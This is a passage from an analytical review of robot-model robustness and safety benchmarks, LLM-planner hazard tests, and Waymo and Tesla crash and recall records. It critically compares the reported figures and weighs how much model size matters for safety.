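LIBERO-MOR covers more of the ways a robot can go wrong. Chen and colleagues altered the scene, images and instruction, as well as the robot's measurements of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. They tested seven models with 22 kinds of fault at three levels of severity. They ran each model 200 times under normal conditions and 13,200 times with faults.

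| Model | Normal runs | Altered runs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50% |

The ranking changes somewhat between normal and altered runs. CogACT moves from fifth place to third, and AVA-VLA, which tied with GR00T N1.7 in normal runs, falls almost 8 points behind it. The first two and last two models keep their places. The top six models are within 4.5 points of each other in normal runs, and chance matters a good deal for differences this small with only 200 runs per model. In altered runs they are spread over 14 points.

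The smaller π0.5 came first, while OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, the two models whose checkpoint names give a size of 7 billion parameters, came last. A buyer who chose a larger model for its size alone could therefore have ended up with a worse one. This isn't evidence that size is harmful, because π0.5 also differed in its pretraining and in how it generates movements.

The average also hides failures that matter more in an extreme situation. π0.5 had the best average, but it completed none of its 200 runs when the images were strongly out of focus and one when they had strong motion blur. TBD-VLA, about 3 points behind on average, completed 55.5% of its runs with the out-of-focus images and 64.5% with the motion blur. In an ordinary kitchen, grease on the lens or a sudden movement of the camera could blur a robot's images. The model with the best average may therefore be the wrong choice where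 blur is likely.

Across the seven models, the most damaging fault was an object or mask covering part of the image, with an average retention of 33%. Errors in the gripper's measured position came next, at 39%. Delayed commands also reduced every model's performance.

Some near-total failures may have a technical cause. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 0.5% of runs with one irrelevant clause added to the instruction. Yet it scores 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus's wording tests, some of which also add irrelevant remarks. Chen and colleagues suggest checking how the model formats and processes such instructions. A small difference in how the two benchmarks combine the sentences could affect the results more than what the sentences mean.

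There is also reason to doubt that the faults alone caused such large drops in success. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 90, a loss that most people would not notice, lowered π0.5's success from 97.0% to 74.5%. Both π0.5 and TBD-VLA succeeded more often with five extra objects on the table than with one (93.0% against 75.5% for π0.5, and 88.0% against 78.5% for TBD-VLA), whereas a real weakness for clutter would make them succeed less often with five.

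Part of the loss may therefore come from some other difference between the normal and altered runs. For example, long tasks make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a software fault that affected only those tasks would lower the score by about this much. This explanation is a guess. If the runs with mild compression served as the baseline, π0.5's retention would rise from 65% to 84%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 53% to 69%. Both models would still collapse under strong blur.

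### Recovering from a mistake

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often robots recover from mistakes such as dropping a cup. They ran several robot models on LIBERO tasks and collected 2,178 situations in which a model had made a mistake but could still complete the task. They used a 27-billion-parameter language model to help locate each mistake in the video and grade how hard it was to correct.

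In the test, the simulator restores the scene as it was after the mistake. It also shifts loose objects by up to 2 cm and starts half of the runs with the gripper closed. The policy then has up to 520 steps to complete the original task. The averages below cover six policies and four groups of tasks, each weighted equally.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the same action again | 33% |
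| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has moved slightly | 22% |
| 3 | Restore an object first, such as a bowl that has tipped over | 14% |
| 4 | Clear away something that now blocks the task | 3% |

On the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies succeeded at level 4. Even at level 1, where little has changed, they failed in about two thirds of runs. The results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical in seven of 16 places, which may be a copying error, so some of the individual figures may be unreliable.

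Liu and colleagues retrained all six designs with language backbones of 3 or 4 billion parameters, so their OpenVLA-OFT is not the 7-billion-parameter model of the same name in LIBERO-Plus. The similar backbone sizes make the comparison between designs fairer, but the test can't show whether a model with a larger backbone would recover more often.

Standard scores were again a poor guide to how well a policy recovers from mistakes. Wan2-Policy, which builds on a model that generates video, beat GR00T N1.5 by 14.4 points on the largest group of standard tasks but scored 5 points lower after mistakes. The two policies based on world models often recovered less well than the others. Liu and colleagues note that these two recovered more consistently from task to task, but a policy that fails on almost every task is also consistent.

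The theory discussed earlier suggests that training on mistakes should help. Liu and colleagues collected 3,184 recordings of people recovering from mistakes and added them to the training data. GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's rose to 25.4%, from either 20.8% (the figure in the paper's text) or 23.0% (calculated from its detailed results). Success on the standard tasks hardly changed. Recordings of other policies' mistakes may be less useful than the method Ross and colleagues analysed, in which an expert keeps correcting the learner in the states it reaches itself.

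Robots also recovered less often as the number of movements between observations rose from 4 to 32. At 20 movements per second, a robot making 32 movements acts for 1.6 seconds without using a new image. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, however, chunks of four or eight movements reduced the build-up of small errors, so the best chunk length probably depends on whether small errors or sudden changes are the greater danger.

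The benchmark deliberately includes only recoverable situations, so it leaves out accidents such as a robot spilling boiling water on someone. The results show that current designs often fail to correct mistakes that a person could fix, which makes it more important for a robot near people to avoid the first mistake.

### One checkpoint in two simulators

The largest reported drop comes from *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a test of whether robots are ready for industrial use. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, on one of LIBERO's task groups, where it then succeeded in 97.65% of runs. In another simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, the same checkpoint failed all 68 pick-and-place scenarios, including those with standard objects and good lighting.

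Kim concludes that the model's skill did not transfer between simulators. A fault in the connection between the model and the simulator could also explain a score of exactly zero. Kim rejects this explanation because a scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios. That result shows that the arm can do the tasks, but a scripted controller doesn't need to interpret camera images, and its output doesn't need the same conversion as a model's.

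Several details make a fault plausible. Kim trained the model with images from two cameras, one in front of the robot and one on its wrist, but the description of the new simulator mentions only one. The software also multiplies the models' movements by fixed factors, and a wrong factor would make an arm stop short of an object or overshoot it. The gripper signal could also have been reversed. Models follow different conventions for this signal, so the software that Chen and colleagues used to connect them to LIBERO converts it for several of them. A reversed signal would make the gripper close on nothing, and all 68 of GR00T's failures were missed grasps.

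To settle the question, one could record demonstrations in Isaac Sim, fine-tune the model on them and run it through the same software. If it then succeeded, that would show that the connection works and that the model had earlier failed to transfer. Even then, the simulator would not be the only change. Kim writes in one place that the environment and camera stayed the same, but in another that the objects, tables, camera positions and lighting differed.

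Kim tested six other entries, and none of them completed a single scenario. The collisions are still of interest, because they are a rare measure of possible harm across models of different sizes:

| Model | Size | Runs with a collision, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 27M | 8 |
| Octo-Base | 93M | 13 |
| SmolVLA | 450M | 66 |
| GR00T N1.6, before fine-tuning | 3B | 8 |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 3B | 0 |
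| π0 | 3.5B | 0 |
| OpenVLA | 7B | 0 |

Kim suggests that larger and better-trained models learn to avoid collisions before they learn to complete a task. The three largest models in the table have versions without collisions, but the pattern is weak. The smallest model had as many collisions as the original GR00T N1.6, which is about 100 times its size, although a more detailed breakdown gives 14 collisions for the smallest model. Fine-tuning removed GR00T's collisions without changing its size. Kim thinks SmolVLA's many collisions probably came from movements that were too large.

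An absence of collisions is also hard to interpret when a robot never completes its task, because an arm that stayed still would have none. ROBOGATE's overall score still gives 25 of its 100 points for avoiding collisions, and the fine-tuned GR00T received 49 points in total without picking up any object. To show that a model is safer, a test would have to compare collisions between robots doing a similar amount of useful work.

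### What a high LIBERO score is worth

Almost all of these models score above 75% under standard conditions, and many score above 90%. Grachev and colleagues' lookup program reached 91.7% just by copying from the demonstrations, so a score of 90% doesn't show that a model has learned to do more than copy.

This also makes standard LIBERO poorly suited to measuring the effect of model size. If a policy can succeed in about 92% of runs by copying demonstrations, anything else a larger model has learned can raise its score by only about 8 points. Differences within that range can still be real. π0.5 failed in 2.3% of runs and the lookup in 8.3%, a reduction of almost three quarters. But that improvement was measured in scenes close to the demonstrations. A robot that matches its current view to a stored one has nothing useful to retrieve in an emergency the demonstrations don't include, such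 as a stove fire.

Copying demonstrations can still succeed when the tasks are altered. The lookup completed 82.4% of Grachev and colleagues' altered runs, so a model that scores 80% on such a test may look robust but do worse than the lookup. Researchers who report robustness could run a lookup on the same altered tasks to show how much of a model's score requires more than copying the demonstrations.

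*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* studied robots that pick up objects on request. It found that more training data did not restore instruction following in fully randomised scenes, where copying is harder. The study suggests that the larger model may have kept a small advantage, but even if real, this advantage would leave most of the problem unsolved. The problem matters for safety as well as success, because a robot that grasps well but follows instructions poorly could hand someone a knife when they asked for a spoon.

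## Safety tests of planners and action policies

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence available on whether larger planners choose safer plans. It introduces DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks, and illustrates it with the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." A robot can complete this task by putting the knife on the table, within the child's reach. Putting the knife in a drawer and closing the drawer also completes the task, and keeps the knife away from the child.

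### How DESPITE checks a plan

Each DESPITE task is written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. It lists the objects, the facts about the scene and the actions available to the robot, with what each action requires and changes. In the knife task, one of the facts is that a child is near the table. The planner is not given the rule that putting a knife on a table adds to a danger counter when a child is near the table. A program runs the planner's actions one by one, and the plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. Many earlier benchmarks used a second language model as the judge, but this program always gives the same plan the same verdict.

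A language model generated 33,728 candidate tasks from collections of household chores, a database of social norms and US hospital records of injuries from consumer products. Automated checks removed 46% of them, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. The remaining tasks cover dangers such as burns and cuts, but also privacy violations and a delivery robot interrupting a church service.

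Zhang and colleagues report three main scores:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, whether or not it is dangerous.
- Safety (S) is the share for which the plan reaches the goal without triggering any danger.
- Safety intention (SI), mentioned earlier, is the share of plans that avoid danger, even if they wouldn't work.

To measure SI, the program changes the state just enough for each action to go ahead. Otherwise, a plan that failed at its first step would never reach the dangerous one. If a plan puts the knife on the table without first picking it up, the program sets the state so that the robot is already holding it, and the danger counter rises as usual.

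The main results cover 23 language models on a "hard split" of 1,044 tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because a panel of seven models often failed them, so the absolute scores would be higher on the full benchmark.

### What a tenfold increase in size adds

Eighteen of the models are open, with known sizes from 3 to 671 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues fitted a line to each score against the logarithm of model size. Each tenfold increase in size adds 26.8 percentage points to F, 12.0 to S and 4.5 to SI. The effect on SI is small but probably not zero, since the 95% interval for its ratio to the effect on F runs from 0.05 to 0.34.

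A planner has to find a workable plan and also avoid the danger, so S should be roughly the product of the other two scores:

$$S \approx F \times SI$$

Across all 23 models, this product explains 99% of the variation in S. It gives 0.5% × 41.4%, or 0.2%, for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 52.5% × 52.0%, or about 27%, for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Most of this gain in safe plans comes from better planning. If SI had stayed at 41.4%, the larger model would still have reached about 22%. If only SI had risen, the result would have been 0.3%.

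The formula is only approximate. The 405-billion-parameter model's measured S was 21.6%, below the predicted 27%, because its workable plans were less safe than its broken ones. About 41% of the workable plans avoided danger, but the published scores imply that about 64% of the broken ones did.

One possible explanation is that a broken plan sometimes leaves out the dangerous step by accident. The program also skips any action that the task doesn't define, so a planner that wrote only nonsense would have an SI of 100%. Small models write more broken plans, which may inflate their SI and hide some of the benefit of size. But Zhang and colleagues compared SI with human judgement on 50 plans and found no disagreement, so the distortion may be small. Another explanation is that tasks about privacy or manners need shorter plans, but planners more often miss the danger in them.

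### The same families at different sizes

The 18 models come from different families and generations, so the fitted lines mix the effect of size with other changes. Comparing closely related models separates the effect of size better. The last column is the difference between F and S.

| Model | Size | F | S | SI | Workable but dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% | 0.3% |
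| Llama 3 | 70B | 18.3% | 6.4% | 49.6% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 3.9% | 1.1% | 45.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 21.7% | 8.7% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 7.4% | 1.1% | 37.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 31.5% | 12.3% | 51.3% | 19.2% |

Increasing model size from about 8 to about 70 billion parameters raised SI by 4, 10 and 14 points in the three families, on average about twice what the fitted line predicts. A further increase to 405 billion lowered SI by 4 points, which could be chance with 1,044 tasks. Size may therefore help planners avoid danger only up to some point, much as success levelled off in several of the VLA experiments. This reading is tentative because only one family in the table has a model above 72 billion parameters.

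The last column matters more for someone standing next to the robot. From the small to the large Llama 3.1 model, the share of tasks with a safe, workable plan rose from 1% to 22%, but the share with a dangerous, workable plan rose from 3% to 31%. If the robot's software rejects any plan it can't complete, the large model is useful but much more dangerous than the small one, which completes almost no tasks, safely or otherwise. The comparison changes if the robot starts plans it can't finish. More than half of the small model's plans include a dangerous action, which the robot may reach before it gets stuck.

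### Three planners that do better

Three proprietary models avoided danger much more often than any open model. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had an SI of 81%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 72%. The open models ranged from 38% to 57%. GPT-5 still wrote workable but dangerous plans for 18.5% of the tasks.

Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so size could be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be the main part. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at the fitted rate, an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5's SI. That extrapolates far beyond the data, but it illustrates how slowly SI rises with model size.

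Step-by-step reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference either. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has the same 671 billion parameters with and without its thinking mode. Thinking raised its F from 51% to 99% and its SI from 46% to 57%. The gain in SI is larger than a hundredfold increase in size would bring at the fitted rate, but the model is still far behind GPT-5. Thinking hardly changed SI for one Qwen3 model and raised it by 4 points for another, and both became worse at planning.

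Proprietary training without reasoning wasn't enough for a high SI in these tests. GPT-5.1, which Zhang and colleagues class as a non-reasoning model, reached only 54.5%, although OpenAI describes its safety training in much the same way as GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a high SI requires both reasoning and some undisclosed part of the training. This is a guess based on three models, and the tests, from November 2025, don't cover models released since.

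### What the text leaves out

DESPITE gives the planner every relevant fact in clean text, but a real robot would first have to notice those facts, such as the presence of a child. Zhang and colleagues argue that a planner which fails with complete information is unlikely to do better with a camera, so real failure rates should be higher. Their test with irrelevant information supports this. When they added between 2 and 64 useless actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, SI fell by an average of 11 points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its SI fell by 24 points, so irrelevant detail can make a planner more dangerous without making it visibly less capable.

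The scores also give every danger the same weight. Adding salt without checking whether the dish is already salty counts against a robot as much as leaving a knife near a child. A larger model could therefore avoid more of the serious dangers and fewer of the trivial ones, or the reverse, with no change in its SI.

### Planners that see the scene

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) tested planners that receive images from a simulated home and choose one action at a time. It has 161 household scenarios with 388 hazards. Some hazards become visible only after the robot has acted, for example when it takes a plate out of a cabinet and the plate is dirty.

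The simulator checks each hazard at the step where it matters. A robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate fails, even though the final scene looks fine. Some precautions have to come before a risky step, such as moving an oil bottle off the stove before lighting the burner, and others after it, such as turning the stove off.

IS-Bench includes models of several sizes from the same families, which makes it more useful than most safety tests for judging the effect of size. In the results below, the prompt contained only a general reminder to consider hazards. The fifth column is calculated from the third and fourth.

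| Model | Size | Task completed | Completed safely | Safe share of completed tasks | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 8B | 11.8% | 3.1% | 26% | 22.0% | 43.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 38B | 47.8% | 23.6% | 49% | 29.7% | 73.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 78B | 57.6% | 24.8% | 43% | 26.5% | 75.2% |
| InternVL3 | 8B | 44.1% | 19.9% | 45% | 21.7% | 64.8% |
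| InternVL3 | 38B | 57.8% | 23.6% | 41% | 16.0% | 78.9% |
| InternVL3 | 78B | 71.4% | 32.3% | 45% | 18.3% | 81.8% |

The InternVL3 results closely resemble those of DESPITE. The largest model completed more tasks safely than the smallest, but the safe share of completed tasks was 45% for both. The largest model therefore also completed more tasks unsafely, at 39% of all tasks compared with 24% for the smallest. The InternVL2.5 models did improve between 8 and 38 billion parameters, although the smallest completed so few tasks that its safe share is uncertain.

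Model size helped much more with precautions taken after a risky step than with those taken before it. The larger InternVL3 models turned off the stove more often, but they were no better at clearing away the oil before turning it on. Lu and colleagues suggest that a planner can work out many of the later precautions from its list of past actions, while the earlier ones depend on noticing something in the images. In an emergency the earlier ones matter more, because turning off the stove doesn't help once the oil has caught fire.

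They also asked each model to name the hazards before it started. In InternVL3, the share of hazards named rose from 27% at 8 billion parameters to 43% at 38 billion, then stayed about the same above that size. In Qwen2.5-VL, the 7-billion-parameter version named more hazards than the 72-billion-parameter version (50% against 43%).

When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o took 94% of the earlier precautions instead of 17%, so its main problem was evidently noticing hazards rather than dealing with them. With the same prompt, the largest InternVL3 model still took only about half of these precautions, so noticing hazards isn't the only obstacle. Asking the models to reason about hazards first was less effective. It raised the share of precautions taken by 9 points on average but lowered task completion by about the same amount.

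### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

In other planner tests too, models that recognise hazards don't always plan safely. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports that some models recognise hazards well when asked about an image but handle them poorly when planning in the same kind of scene, while smaller models struggle with both. *CAPSafe* (2026) similarly reports that models which judge single actions well don't necessarily write safe long plans. Better answers to safety questions are therefore weak evidence that a larger model would run a robot more safely.

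Tests of recognition alone are still useful, because a robot can't deliberately avoid a hazard it doesn't recognise. ASIMOV-2.0, the benchmark used in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), uses text, images and video to test whether models can estimate the risk and severity of injuries and respond before an accident happens. It also tests whether they stay within the limits of a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) measures how well models detect unsafe robot actions in the home and concludes that size alone doesn't guarantee better safety performance. A model with 0.5 billion parameters tended to overestimate hazards, some mid-sized ones seriously underestimated them, and one with 8 billion judged severity best. If this pattern holds more widely, a moderate increase in size could make a robot's warnings less reliable, even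 if a larger increase improves them.

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an extreme situation in *Before We Trust Them*. They told five language models that a building was on fire and asked which of four directions to take. In the easy version, all five chose the exit every time. The hard version mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 trials, but Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did so in only 46. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 trials and sent people to the documents in 32.

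The smallest model's weak result is consistent with the idea that size helps, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's result suggests that a newer model is not always safer than the last. The 100 trials appear to repeat the same prompt, so they measure how consistently a model answers one question, not how it would handle different fires.

### Action policies that have fewer accidents

VLAs and other action policies can also cause harm through clumsiness, for example by brushing against a hot pot. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) documents examples even in successful runs, where the robot briefly pressed too hard or knocked aside an object unrelated to the task.

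Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, measured such accidents in 66 simulated tasks. Their software tracks contact force, distance from hot objects, clearance from edges and obstacles, the gap between the robot's two arms and the order of the steps. A run is unsafe if any of these crosses a hard limit. They report full results for four policies:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | All unsafe runs |
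|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 21% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 36% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 49% |

The policy that succeeded most often was also the safest, though it was unsafe in about a fifth of its runs. The weakest policy was unsafe in 54% of its failures, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-OFT. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends largely on good perception and control, so more capable policies are generally safer.

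This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenVLA-OFT, the largest of the four models at 7 billion parameters, also has a different architecture and kind of pretraining. In another test on ten of the scenarios, π0.5 and π0 did better than OpenVLA-OFT as the layouts became more crowded and hazardous, although each is about half its size.

Every policy became less safe when conditions changed. Tighter spaces and added hazards reduced safety the most, while ordinary rewording had little effect. When Lyu and colleagues degraded the camera images, the robots' accumulated risk rose clearly before their success rates collapsed, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have noticed the problem late.

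### The same skill in a dangerous setting

Every instruction in the main comparison by Lyu and colleagues has a safe way to carry it out. *HazardArena*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind LIBERO-MOR), tests what robots do when the instruction itself is dangerous. It pairs scenes that require almost the same movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot and inserting a fork into a power strip. A robot that fails at both tasks is incapable, but one that fails only at the dangerous task might be recognising the danger.

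They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions of ten tasks, then tested them on the safe and unsafe versions. They counted completed tasks and how often the robot reached the point just before harm, such as holding the fork at the socket. The averages below are calculated from their results for the ten tasks.

| Model | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed | Reached the point just before harm |
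|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

Each model completed the dangerous tasks almost as often as the safe ones, and success rates on both rose together during training. Early in training, π0 never succeeded in putting something harmful in a drinking glass. By the end it did so in 34% of runs, although it was trained only on safe demonstrations.

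HazardArena doesn't isolate the effect of size either. The early and late versions of π0 have the same number of parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of more training. The four models differ in size, but Chen and colleagues also used different training settings for each. The largest, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the fewest dangerous tasks, but it also completed only 7% of the safe ones, so its low rate isn't evidence of caution.

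The result also held on a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues ran π0 for 100 trials per instruction, using a disconnected power strip and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The model completed 46% of the safe tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones. When told to hand something to the mannequin, it succeeded in 89% of trials with safe objects and 82% with a dangerous one.

Lack of knowledge may not be the main cause, because general vision-language models recognised most electrical, fire and privacy hazards when Chen and colleagues asked them to judge the same kinds of scene. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on actions suppresses this knowledge or fails to connect it to movement. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) offers some support, as it found that VLAs' internal responses to videos of danger were more pronounced in the vision and language parts of the network. But ordinary changes in the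 video also affected those responses, so they may not reflect danger alone. A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations never included a refusal, so behaviour cloning did not teach the VLAs to stop.

To test this, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the robot approaches the scene and then withdraws. In simulation, π0's dangerous completions fell from 33% to 4%, with no loss on the safe tasks and no change in model size. On the real arm they fell from 40% to 0.4%. But the added demonstrations seem to come from the same tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that π0 would refuse a hazard it hadn't been trained to refuse. The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in tasks whose safe and dangerous versions look or sound alike, such as handing an object to a baby. A larger model might generalise better from the withdrawal demonstrations, as Howe and colleagues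 found for language models under attack, but nobody has tested this with HazardArena.

### Why a better robot can be both safer and more dangerous

Lyu and colleagues found that more capable policies caused less harm, and Chen and colleagues found that greater capability led to more. Both can be true, because competence removes accidents caused by clumsiness, while recognising a hazard is a separate ability. A simple formula for expected harm per job keeps the two apart:

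$$\text{harm} = (1-q)\,a + q\,w\,c\,(1-r)$$

Here $q$ is the share of jobs that are dangerous in themselves, like putting a fork into a power strip, and $a$ is the rate of accidents in ordinary jobs. The robot is physically able to complete a dangerous job with probability $c$, and it recognises the danger and declines with probability $r$. A completed dangerous job does $w$ times as much harm as an ordinary accident.

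Suppose that 1% of jobs are dangerous and that two robots each decline 10% of the dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, though the 10% rate is close to what π0's results would imply before refusal training. The clumsy robot has accidents in 20% of ordinary jobs and can complete 30% of the dangerous ones. The skilled robot has accidents in 5% of ordinary jobs and can complete 90% of the dangerous ones.

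| | Clumsy robot | Skilled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if a dangerous job is as bad as an ordinary accident | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Harm if it is 100 times as bad | 0.47 | 0.86 |

The skilled robot is much safer if all harm is equally serious. It becomes more dangerous than the clumsy robot once a completed dangerous job is about 28 times as bad as an ordinary accident. At 100 times as bad, it would have to decline about 54% of dangerous jobs, instead of 10%, to be as safe as the clumsy robot.

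Neither HazardArena nor ForesightSafety-VLA includes a comparison that measures how an action policy's parameter count alone affects its accident rate or its chance of declining a task. A direct test would fine-tune models of several sizes from one family on the same safe demonstrations and run them on HazardArena's paired scenes. The useful result would be the gap between safe and dangerous completions at each size, because a larger model that was only more skilled would complete more of both.

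## What deployed systems show

A test like HazardArena covers a few tasks in a few scenes. Deployed systems work among people for years, so their records can include dangers that no researcher thought to test. Driverless cars have some of the most informative records, because their US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo also publishes the distance its cars drive. A driving system does only one job, but like a robot foundation model, it turns sensor data into movement near people.

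A comparable record for factory or household robots would need to count injuries and either hours worked or objects handled. GEN-1's 99% is a success rate, not an injury rate. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions robots that have hurt people or damaged themselves, but a list of accidents doesn't give a rate without the hours worked.

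### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, with the number for human drivers taken as exact.

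| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million Waymo miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

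Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons, but other researchers can check the crash counts against the reports to NHTSA. The human figure for injuries is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in these areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, not yet peer-reviewed, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

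The record has little or no data on some conditions where extreme situations might occur. It leaves out freeways, and the five areas get hardly any snow. Waymo also says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. The count of serious injuries may lag because Waymo takes severity from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it has the report.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

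Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They had handled dark signals before, but not so many at once. Requests arrived faster than the remote workers could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also took down mobile networks, which may have made it harder to contact the cars, although Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

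Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and said it would revise its emergency procedures. The added information should reduce the backlog of confirmation requests, but each confirmation it removes was also a safeguard against a wrong decision by the car.

A stationary car may cause no collision, so crash statistics can miss this kind of failure, but it could still do serious harm. Axios points out that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads that emergency crews need. Some of the cars in San Francisco were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car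 separately.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, which happened 11 times between 1 October and 9 November without a collision or injury (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the US while it worked on a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo's headline comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded these incidents even if they had led to injuries.

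The second recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. When passing traffic briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors, the car stopped obeying the signal and drove forward into another vehicle. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished in early November.

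A software update may not fix a robot's unsafe behavior. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they sometimes passed school buses with flashing red lights, and it said all affected cars had received the fix by November. Most of the incidents happened after the cars were updated, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

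### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, so FSD now relies on cameras. Its software is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD software since October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be more, because limits in how Tesla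 stores and labels its data prevented a consistent search.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA published its findings in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

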